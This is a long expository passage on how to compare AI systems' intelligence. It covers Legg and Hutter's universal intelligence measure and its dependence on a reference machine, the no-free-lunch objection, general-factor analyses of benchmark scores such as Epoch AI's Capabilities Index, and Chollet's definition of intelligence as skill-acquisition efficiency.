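Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect could be. They studied a slightly different version of the measure, with a wider class of environments and less weight on later rewards, and described their results as "entirely negative".

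Their main construction starts with any rule that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They imagine an environment that behaves normally while an agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the total weight. AIXI built with that machine will obey the rule because disobeying carries too great a risk of losing all future reward. It will also never learn that the punishment would not come, since the two environments look the same to an agent that obeys. AIXI will break the rule only if it expects almost no reward from obeying.

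Any rule a computer could follow, including "do nothing", can come as close as we like to the top score if we choose the right reference machine. An AIXI built with one machine can also score close to the minimum when we measure it with another. For any particular AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. To get this result, Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight on an environment that never gives a reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always gives the full reward otherwise.

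Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other once we include every computable environment, so we can't rely on dominance to avoid weights, as we could when ranking systems A and B above C. If two agents ever behave differently, there is an environment where both reach the point at which their choices diverge, and from then on one receives the full reward and the other nothing.

Putting nearly all the weight on an environment that favours one agent places that agent ahead. So for any two agents that follow fixed rules and behave differently, one reference machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Keeping only the comparisons that hold on every machine would therefore leave none.

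These proofs show that such machines exist, but not that anyone would have a good reason to use one. Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural, and they don't show that two sensible machines would rank Deep Blue and a simple learning program differently. Some positive results about AIXI also still hold. It predicts sequences well if it maximizes only its next reward, and agents like it eventually do as well as possible in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, provided they plan further and further ahead.

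The results show that the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Once we choose one, the ranking is consistent and complete, but a different machine could give a different ranking.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) extends this argument beyond AIXI. It argues that software affects the world only through an interpreter, so any claim about how well the software performs by itself is subjective. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a practical example, since only the harness differed. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes François Chollet's definition on the same grounds, though Chollet himself rejects an absolute scale.

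### The search for a natural machine

The most direct reply to Leike and Hutter is that we should use one of the more natural reference machines, but it is hard to define "natural" without relying on taste.

Müller tried to identify natural machines by looking at how easily machines can imitate one another. The machine that stores the million coin tosses can imitate the ordinary one if we put a 1 in front of the input, but the ordinary machine needs all million digits to imitate it in return. Müller imagined a random walk that keeps moving from one machine to another that it can imitate. If the walk settled down, the natural machines would be the ones it visited most often. It never settles, because some machines mostly imitate slightly altered copies of themselves, and the walk can follow these copies forever.

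Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism, which is that we can relabel the outputs of any machine, much as we might rename the objects they describe, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing the right labels. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but it works equally well for a relabelled version of such a set. Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will fail too, but supports this with an analogy to physics, not a general proof.

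A more modest proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short translator, and vice versa. This rules out Müller's million-digit machine, but it is less effective against the machines that make AIXI obey a rule. According to Leike and Hutter, such a machine may need only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one, even if AIXI will break the rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translator that lets the standard machine imitate this one has to describe the rule, but it can still be short if the rule is as simple as "do nothing".

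Short translators also leave a lot of room for rankings to change. If the translators are up to 10 bits long in each direction, each weight can grow or shrink by a factor of about 1,000. One agent's lead over another is then certain to hold only if its weighted advantages are about a million times as large as its rival's. Someone still has to choose the standard machine.

Perhaps everyone could agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point" machine, which people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. They could still write programs in their favourite languages and translate them for the shared machine. The paper argues that the choice of machine then matters little for its own results, which concern learning from data. If people used such a machine to compare agents, they could all use the same comparison,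 but it would still be arbitrary, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

### Restricting the environments

Another reply is to exclude the strange environments that cause the trouble. If we considered only environments in which an agent can recover from any mistake, no threat of permanent punishment could stop it from exploring. But restricting the class of environments doesn't always help. The environments that Leike and Hutter use against dominance are fairly simple, with only a finite number of internal states, so they remain in many smaller classes.

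The C-test, which the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, restricts the class much further. It consists of letter sequences to continue, like those in IQ tests. For example, the next letter in a, d, g, j is m. Each sequence has one explanation that is much simpler than the others, which Legg and Hutter point out makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. People have taken the test, with plausible results. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) develops the idea further with a C-test that uses language models as its reference.

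Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that people only have to find patterns, without having to act and deal with the consequences. More generally, restricting the environments makes the ranking more stable, but the ranking then covers less of what Legg and Hutter meant by a "wide range of environments", and someone has to decide what to leave out.

### No free lunch

Some critics think that no such measure can exist because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a well-known version of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose we have seen a thousand zeros in a row and have to predict the next digit. If every possible sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, half of those that start with a thousand zeros continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so it makes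 no difference what we predict. If all problems were like this, no agent could be more intelligent than another in general.

Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the theorem assumes that all problems count equally, whereas their measure gives simple environments more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) draws the same contrast between a uniform weighting and one that favours simplicity. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter add that the theorem's assumption seems absurd for the real world, where we can usually learn something about the future from the past.

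But the theorem does show that the measure can rank agents only because it gives more weight to some environments than others. With equal weights, the differences between agents disappear. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent gets the highest possible score exactly when it acts optimally given the measure's own weights. If those weights don't suit the world we live in, an agent with the highest score may not perform well here.

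We can agree that the world has patterns without agreeing that the shortest programs on a particular machine are the best guide to them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The weights also heavily favour simple environments. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, has a weight of less than one in 10³⁰. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Simulating a call centre, for example, would probably take far more than 100 bits.

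Two agents that differ only in how well they handle complex work will have almost identical scores, and many people who compare AI systems care most about those differences. This is true even if Legg and Hutter are right to argue that any agent with a very high score must also perform reasonably well in many complex environments.

### A score that nobody can calculate

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and accepted its weights, nobody could calculate the scores. To find the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some programs run forever, and no general method can tell us which ones. If we find a program that produces the environment, we know the complexity is no higher than that program's length, but we can't in general be sure that there isn't a shorter one.

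Legg and Hutter don't think this makes the definition useless. They compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, which also has no complete test. We can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern and provisionally treat it as random if we find none. Defining randomness as "passing these ten tests" would be worse, because someone could design an orderly sequence that passed all ten. Companies that train models to do well on popular benchmarks create a similar problem for anyone who defines intelligence by those benchmarks.

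The definition can therefore guide people who design tests. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs to serve as environments, trying an agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. To make the definition computable, they also suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that accounts for both program length and running time. But a tester would still need a reference machine, and would have to decide how to weigh length against time and how many environments to try. Two testers who decided differently could rank the same agents differently, and neither could check their results against the true scores.

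People who need actual numbers often use a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with such a sum. The mathematician and the manager used the same kind of sum but disagreed about the weights.

Legg and Hutter still find the theory useful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that they co-wrote, describes a continuum of machine intelligence with the theoretical ideal, Universal AI, at its far end. To forecast how quickly real systems will improve, however, the report recommends combining the results of many benchmarks.

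## The view that one common factor lies behind test scores

Legg and Hutter's theory covers all possible agents, but nobody can calculate the scores it defines. A more practical approach starts with the benchmark scores of existing AI models. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a single number can summarise most of the differences between the models, and how people weight the benchmarks matters much less.

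In the extreme case, each system has one underlying level of ability, and its score on every test rises with that level. The system with the higher level then scores higher on every test, so the mathematician and the call centre manager will agree about which is ahead, whatever weights they give the tests.

Real scores don't line up perfectly, but people who weight the tests differently can still agree on most rankings. Suppose the mathematician and the manager keep their original weights and rank hundreds of systems whose scores follow a bell curve and vary equally widely on all three tests. If scores on the three tests are unrelated, the two people's totals have a correlation of 0.64, where 0 would mean no relationship, and they rank about 28% of pairs in opposite orders. If each test instead has a correlation of 0.73 with the others, which is typical of studies of AI models, the totals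 have a correlation of 0.95, and the two people disagree on only about 10% of pairs, most of which have similar totals.

### From school marks to g

The idea of a common factor comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests. Spearman proposed that one general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all mental tests, alongside abilities specific to each test.

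Researchers look for a general factor using factor analysis or a closely related method, principal component analysis. Roughly, both find the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. The weights come from patterns in the data rather than from anyone's opinion about what matters.

In people, mental tests correlate with one another at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor (g) accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The factor is not specific to one set of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

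Such percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation) accounts for 62.5% of the variation in four tests but only 51% in forty. For *K* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. A study with few benchmarks will therefore tend to report a stronger factor than one with many, even if the benchmarks are equally correlated.

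### A summary or a cause

The general factor in test scores might summarise the scores without causing them, just as a stock market index summarises share prices without causing them to rise or fall. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. The pattern is very well established, but psychologists still disagree about whether the capacity exists.

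Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how test scores could correlate without a common factor. In his model, the mind contains a huge number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. A person's score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If each test uses half of all the elements, any two tests will share about half of the ones they use, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to what psychologists find in people. To get a correlation of 0.73, each test would have to use about 73% of the elements.

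Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, relies less on chance. Most tests require a few of the same processes, such as keeping attention on the task, along with skills specific to each test. Someone with poor attention will lose marks in vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. Factor analysis will find a general factor, even though attention is only one of many processes behind the scores. Other psychologists think that abilities help each other develop, as when learning to read makes it easier to learn mathematics.

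A statistical summary is enough to say which of two models did better overall on the tests they took. To predict how a model will do on a task unlike any of those tests, we need some reason to think that the same causes will affect its performance on that task.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a single number of this kind for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is meant to compare models across many years. Benchmarks that separate today's best models are too hard for old models, and today's best models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, so two models from different years may never have been tested on the same benchmark.

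The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. If two pupils each answer ten questions correctly, but one had harder questions, they haven't done equally well. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Ho and colleagues do something similar with models instead of pupils and whole benchmarks instead of questions. Their formula is:

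score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the score is 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% must be 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is about 0.88. A model that scores 27% must be 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is about 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

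Two models that have taken different tests can be compared through a third model that has taken both. Suppose model P scores 88% on an easy benchmark, model Q scores 73% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model R scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. This places R about 3 units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the hard benchmark is about 3 units harder. P is 2 units above the easy benchmark. Q is 1 unit above the hard benchmark, and therefore 4 above the easy one, so Q is 2 units ahead of P.

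Real scores are never this neat. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that fitted them best. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI explains that the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Whether equal steps on this scale stand for equal gains is a separate question.

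The evidence for a common factor is how closely this method's predictions match real scores. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The method's ranking of models is not itself evidence, because the formula already assumes a common factor. Each model has only one C, so a model with a higher C must have a higher predicted score on every benchmark with a positive slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do.

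Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

The ECI also has the problem of hidden weights. Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks, and looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. The ECI is calculated to reduce the total error across all scores, so ten coding benchmarks will usually affect a model's number more than one translation benchmark. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indexes for some fields. A model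 might have an ECI of 155 overall but 160 for mathematics, and the mathematician would probably care more about the 160.

Close comparisons are also uncertain. In the original data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that is the difference between scoring 50% and 55%.

### How strong the common factor is

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking an intelligence test. In the 2024 journal version of their study, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The models had taken 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between the tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both numbers are higher than those for people.

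This may partly be because the tests were so similar. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow range of tests, none of which involved spatial ability, may have inflated the result. Models can also answer thousands of questions without tiring, so chance affects their scores less than people's. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

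In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a similar factor in newer models. It accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. The researchers see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since tests that agree so closely may all be missing the same things.

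Benchmarks from different fields also rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared how about 15 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the single number leaves out. In the data behind the ECI, the first principal component accounted for about half of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75%, but the two figures are hard to compare because the studies used different methods and numbers of benchmarks. The analyst also filled in many missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

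Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only just. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This meant that Claude models were worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest, not that they were bad at it.

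### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer thinks the common factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when companies were all building larger versions of much the same kind of model, and that it has weakened as they have specialised. The evidence includes scores on four benchmarks: two in mathematics, one in coding and one in general knowledge.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of variation on the first component |
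|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the last group contains only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how strong a factor could appear by chance. With seven models, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and this would happen more often with four. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in the last period.

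Adding a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, GPQA Diamond, makes the result a little firmer. With all five, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models. But this could have happened without any specialisation. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the differences that remain, so scores on different benchmarks correlate less. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found across 156 models and ten benchmarks also suggests that the common factor has not collapsed.

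Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models improve at some things at the expense of others. However, the method almost guarantees this result. Removing the general factor subtracts each model's overall level from its scores, and a model can be above its overall level on some tests only if it is below that level on others. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the average remaining correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

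The exceptions still had positive correlations, of 0.59 between competition mathematics and difficult science questions and 0.53 between school arithmetic and coding. There may therefore be smaller groups of related abilities beneath the general factor, as psychologists have found in people.

### Later models, bigger models and shared training data

If we gave children aged 5 to 15 a reading test, a sums test and a long jump, their scores would be correlated, because older children tend to do better at all three. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but it would mostly reflect age. Release date may play the same role for AI models, since later models are usually better at almost everything.

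The range of release dates in a sample therefore matters. Epoch AI points out that almost any benchmark will correctly rank models released many years apart, but benchmarks may disagree about models from the same year. Krakauer tested the effect of release dates by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark. With 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but every correlation was still positive. Release dates can therefore explain some of the common factor but not all of it. The correction may remove too much, because if later models have more general ability, subtracting the trend removes some of that ability too.

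Size could have a similar effect. A language model's size is usually its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected size. A factor meant to measure ability would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. This model also fitted the data better than ordinary factor models did, and it predicted results on new benchmarks better than the usual methods based on size.

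In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between model size and the general factor was 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor. A curve fits better, because extra parameters helped small models most, but size still leaves much of the variation unexplained. Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't rule out a general ability. Bigger models might do better because size improves one ability that helps with everything, or because they have room for more separate skills.

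Shared training data could also make scores rise together. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that learns more from this text will get better at law, medicine and arithmetic, since the text covers all of them, even if knowing more law doesn't help with arithmetic. This explanation is much like Thomson's theory, with facts and methods as the elements.

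The common factor could also come partly from which tests people choose. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle test in which people work out the missing pattern in a grid. Scores on it had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average performance on standard benchmarks. The sample was small, with ten models at most, but the common factor would probably look weaker if leaderboards contained more tests like this one.

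### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI groups the possible explanations into two kinds of world. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, which leads developers to improve all of these abilities.

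Decathletes are a useful comparison. If we tested everyone from beginners to Olympic champions, those who were better at the javelin would usually be better at the hurdles. This could be because some people are more athletic, or because serious decathletes practise all ten events. We could not tell from the results alone how much each contributes.

There are examples of both in AI. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary internet text and turned out to be good at many language tasks that had previously required specialised systems.

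The component that Epoch AI calls Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on coding and computer tasks, but its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which might seem unnecessary if improving one ability improved everything. But those data might also improve general ability, so this spending is compatible with a deep world too.

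Whether we live in a contingent or a deep world makes little difference when comparing existing models on familiar kinds of task, but it matters more for predictions. In a contingent world, a developer could build a model that was excellent at chemistry and bad at everything else, and its ECI would be a poor guide to its ability in chemistry. Such a model would be much harder to build in a deep world.

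### What happens when every model prepares for the test

Benchmarks don't always agree as well as the studies above suggest. According to Zhang (2026), the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was only 0.52 across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 put 76% of pairs in the same order.

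One possible reason is that some models have had more practice. A student who has worked through years of past papers may do better in an exam than an equally able student who hasn't. Similarly, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the benchmark.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The rankings then agreed much better. An unofficial summary, Paper Notes' *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gives the new average τ as 0.76, which means the rankings agreed on about 88% of pairs of models.

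Zhang and colleagues report that after this training, the table of scores was "essentially rank one". In an exactly rank-one table, every score is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark, so any set of positive weights on the benchmarks would rank the models the same way. The real table can't have been exactly rank one, since the benchmarks still ranked some pairs of models differently.

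This is some of the best evidence for a common factor, because Zhang and colleagues changed the models' preparation rather than only looking for patterns in existing scores. It suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in the models' practice. The remaining factor might be general ability, but it could also be model size or the amount of text each model learned from. Paper Notes adds that after the extra training, a model's scores were more closely related to how well it predicts text, which fits all three explanations.

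The new ranking also orders models by their potential, and Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use. If the manager wants to use a chatbot as it is, she has no reason to care how good it would become after extra training.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, and checking whether the results match the general factor. If models ranked in their usual order on several such tests, the choice of benchmarks would be a less plausible explanation for the factor, while a very different order would support the contingent view. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so it is hard for them to be sure that a test is unusual.

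The test would be more informative if the models were similar in size and release date, because neither could then explain why some did better. But it still couldn't show whether the better models had one general ability or many separate skills that their developers had improved together.

To find that out, we would need to change one skill and see whether the others change. Developers could make several copies of one model, train each on a different skill, such as coding or translation, and test them all on a wide range of tasks. In a deep world, training on coding should also improve tasks unrelated to code, while in a contingent world it should improve little besides coding. If the gains spread only to related tasks, and were larger for more closely related ones, that would fit Thomson's overlapping elements better than one deep ability.

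Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that we should compare models by their generality, meaning how well they do across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that some hidden intelligence produces the results. They also think an average score isn't enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only at hard tasks and the other also fails at easy ones.

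If scores on different tests rise together, even people who don't believe in a hidden ability behind them can use one number as a summary. But Dhar and colleagues define generality as the expected score on a task drawn from some set, so someone has to decide how likely each task is to be drawn. These probabilities act as weights, and they matter little only if the scores are closely related. Dhar and colleagues report that this isn't always so. Models that did better on ARC-AGI, an earlier series of puzzle tests from ARC Prize, were not always the ones that people preferred when comparing chatbots' answers.

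### Adding people to the scale

A factor that describes how AI models differ from each other may not describe how they differ from people. Similarly, we could probably rank cars fairly well with a single number, because more expensive cars tend to be faster, quieter and more comfortable, but that number would not help us compare a car with a boat.

Suppose two models score 20% and 40% on a set of abstract puzzles, and 70% and 85% on a set of advanced science questions. The second model is ahead on both, so a single number works well. Now suppose an ordinary person scores 95% on the puzzles and 25% on the science questions. In the ECI formula, the person's C would have to be higher than either model's to match the puzzle score but lower than either model's to match the science score, so no single C can match both.

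Real people and models differ in much this way. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models and gave them to ten models and up to 11 people. People got about 44% of Raven's matrices right when the puzzles were presented as symbols in text, compared with 81% for pictures in earlier research. Models generally did better with text. Another test involved finding hidden tokens without checking the same box twice. People with a record of their earlier moves made almost no mistakes, but several models with such a record scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture.

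Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better and worse under roughly the same conditions as people. The other eight either showed no relationship to human performance or tended to do relatively well where people struggled. The human sample was very small, but the result shows why it is risky to give each test a single difficulty for both people and models. The two exceptions suggest that the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

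A 2026 extension of the ECI tries to solve this problem by giving each model, and each of several groups of people, four numbers instead of one. They roughly measure abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. The best models scored higher than every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. Human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles, and the best models were at about the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks. The four numbers were also much better than one number at predicting scores left out of the calculation.

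The positions of the human groups are much less certain than those of the best models. Only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and the calculation produced a single set of skills only with added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

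Someone could therefore accept that GPT-5 is more intelligent than GPT-4, because it is ahead under almost any reasonable weighting of test scores, and still be unable to say whether it is more intelligent than a physicist.

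## The view that intelligence is relative to a stated range of tasks

On one view, "more intelligent" has to be relative to something, usually a range of tasks, just as whether Lyon is far away depends on where you start. This may be why nobody can say whether GPT-5 is more intelligent than a physicist. The comparison can be exact once someone names the range, but on this view it makes no sense to ask which system is more intelligent without one.

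The range has to be more specific than one might expect. Suppose the call centre manager is choosing between two chatbots, F and G. In most months, 70% of her calls are about refunds and 30% are about faulty products, but after Christmas the share about faulty products rises to 40%.

| Chatbot | Refund calls solved | Fault calls solved | All calls solved in most months | All calls solved after Christmas |
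|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 50% | 78% | 74% |
| G | 75% | 80% | 76.5% | 77% |

F solves more calls than G only when more than two thirds of the calls are about refunds, so "customer support" is too vague a description to determine which chatbot is better. The manager also has to say how often each kind of call comes up. These frequencies act as weights, and she can get them by counting her calls rather than choosing them by taste.

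Some judgements need a reference group as well. When we say a seven-year-old reads very well, we usually mean very well for her age. But we don't need a reference group to say which of two children reads better.

### Skill that developers can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet gives one of the most detailed versions of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task isn't intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying huge amounts of practice, without making the system any better at learning other things.

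OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

We usually treat a person's skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. The person must have learned it, probably using abilities that help with other things too. We can't reason this way about a program whose engineers worked out how it should play. Chollet thinks the intelligence in such cases belongs to the engineers and not to the program.

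Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Suppose the manager trains two chatbots to handle calls for a new client, and both end up solving 90% of them. The first needed 20 example calls and the second needed 2,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, as long as both started with similar knowledge. If the first chatbot's developers had already built in the client's returns policy, it may have needed fewer examples only because it had less to learn.

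The manager may not care about this difference if she has plenty of examples and the client's products never change. If she takes on a new client every week, it may matter more to her than either chatbot's current score.

### Chollet's formula in words

For each task, the formula combines five quantities, roughly like this:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

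The value is how much we care about reaching that level of skill at that task. Chollet averages the result over the courses of training a system might go through, and then over all the tasks in the range. A system gets no credit for courses after which it falls short of the required skill.

Chollet defines the last three quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, based on the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's starting state provides. Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system receives during training, relative to the program's length. Irrelevant data doesn't count against a system, and neither does repeating what it has already learned, but if it learns slowly, all the repetitions it needs do count against it.

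Generalisation difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond its training and starting knowledge. It is zero if the simplest solution to the training examples also works in the test, so tasks that only require a system to repeat what it practised add nothing to its score.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both have prior knowledge of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.7. The faster learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0, and the slower one scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5.

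Once we have chosen the tasks and their values, the formula ranks every pair of systems. But it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so, as with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the scores, and they depend on the choice of reference machine.

His simpler advice for real comparisons is to choose tasks that both systems can learn, set a skill level that both can reach, and make sure that they start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach that level. This gives only a partial order, since it can't rank two systems if one never reaches the level.

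Chollet also created a test, the first version of ARC, which is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and solving it should require only knowledge that people may be born with, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish. The score is the share of puzzles that a system solves, so the test measures learning efficiency only indirectly, by limiting the examples. It doesn't correct for what a system already knew. Chollet recommends against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, which seems to rule out language models that have learned from much of the internet.

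### Why Chollet chooses human tasks

Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for all possible agents. Chollet rejects this because the no-free-lunch theorem suggests that any learner is suited to some problems and not others, and he thinks this applies to people too.

He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested many people at running, swimming and sit-ups, we would probably find a general fitness factor. But the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus. Human bodies can do far more than they evolved for, including climbing Everest, but they still cannot survive in most of the universe.

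People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but bad at finding the longest route. Chollet cites research in which they did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost the same, but only finding a short route resembles the navigation our ancestors had to do.

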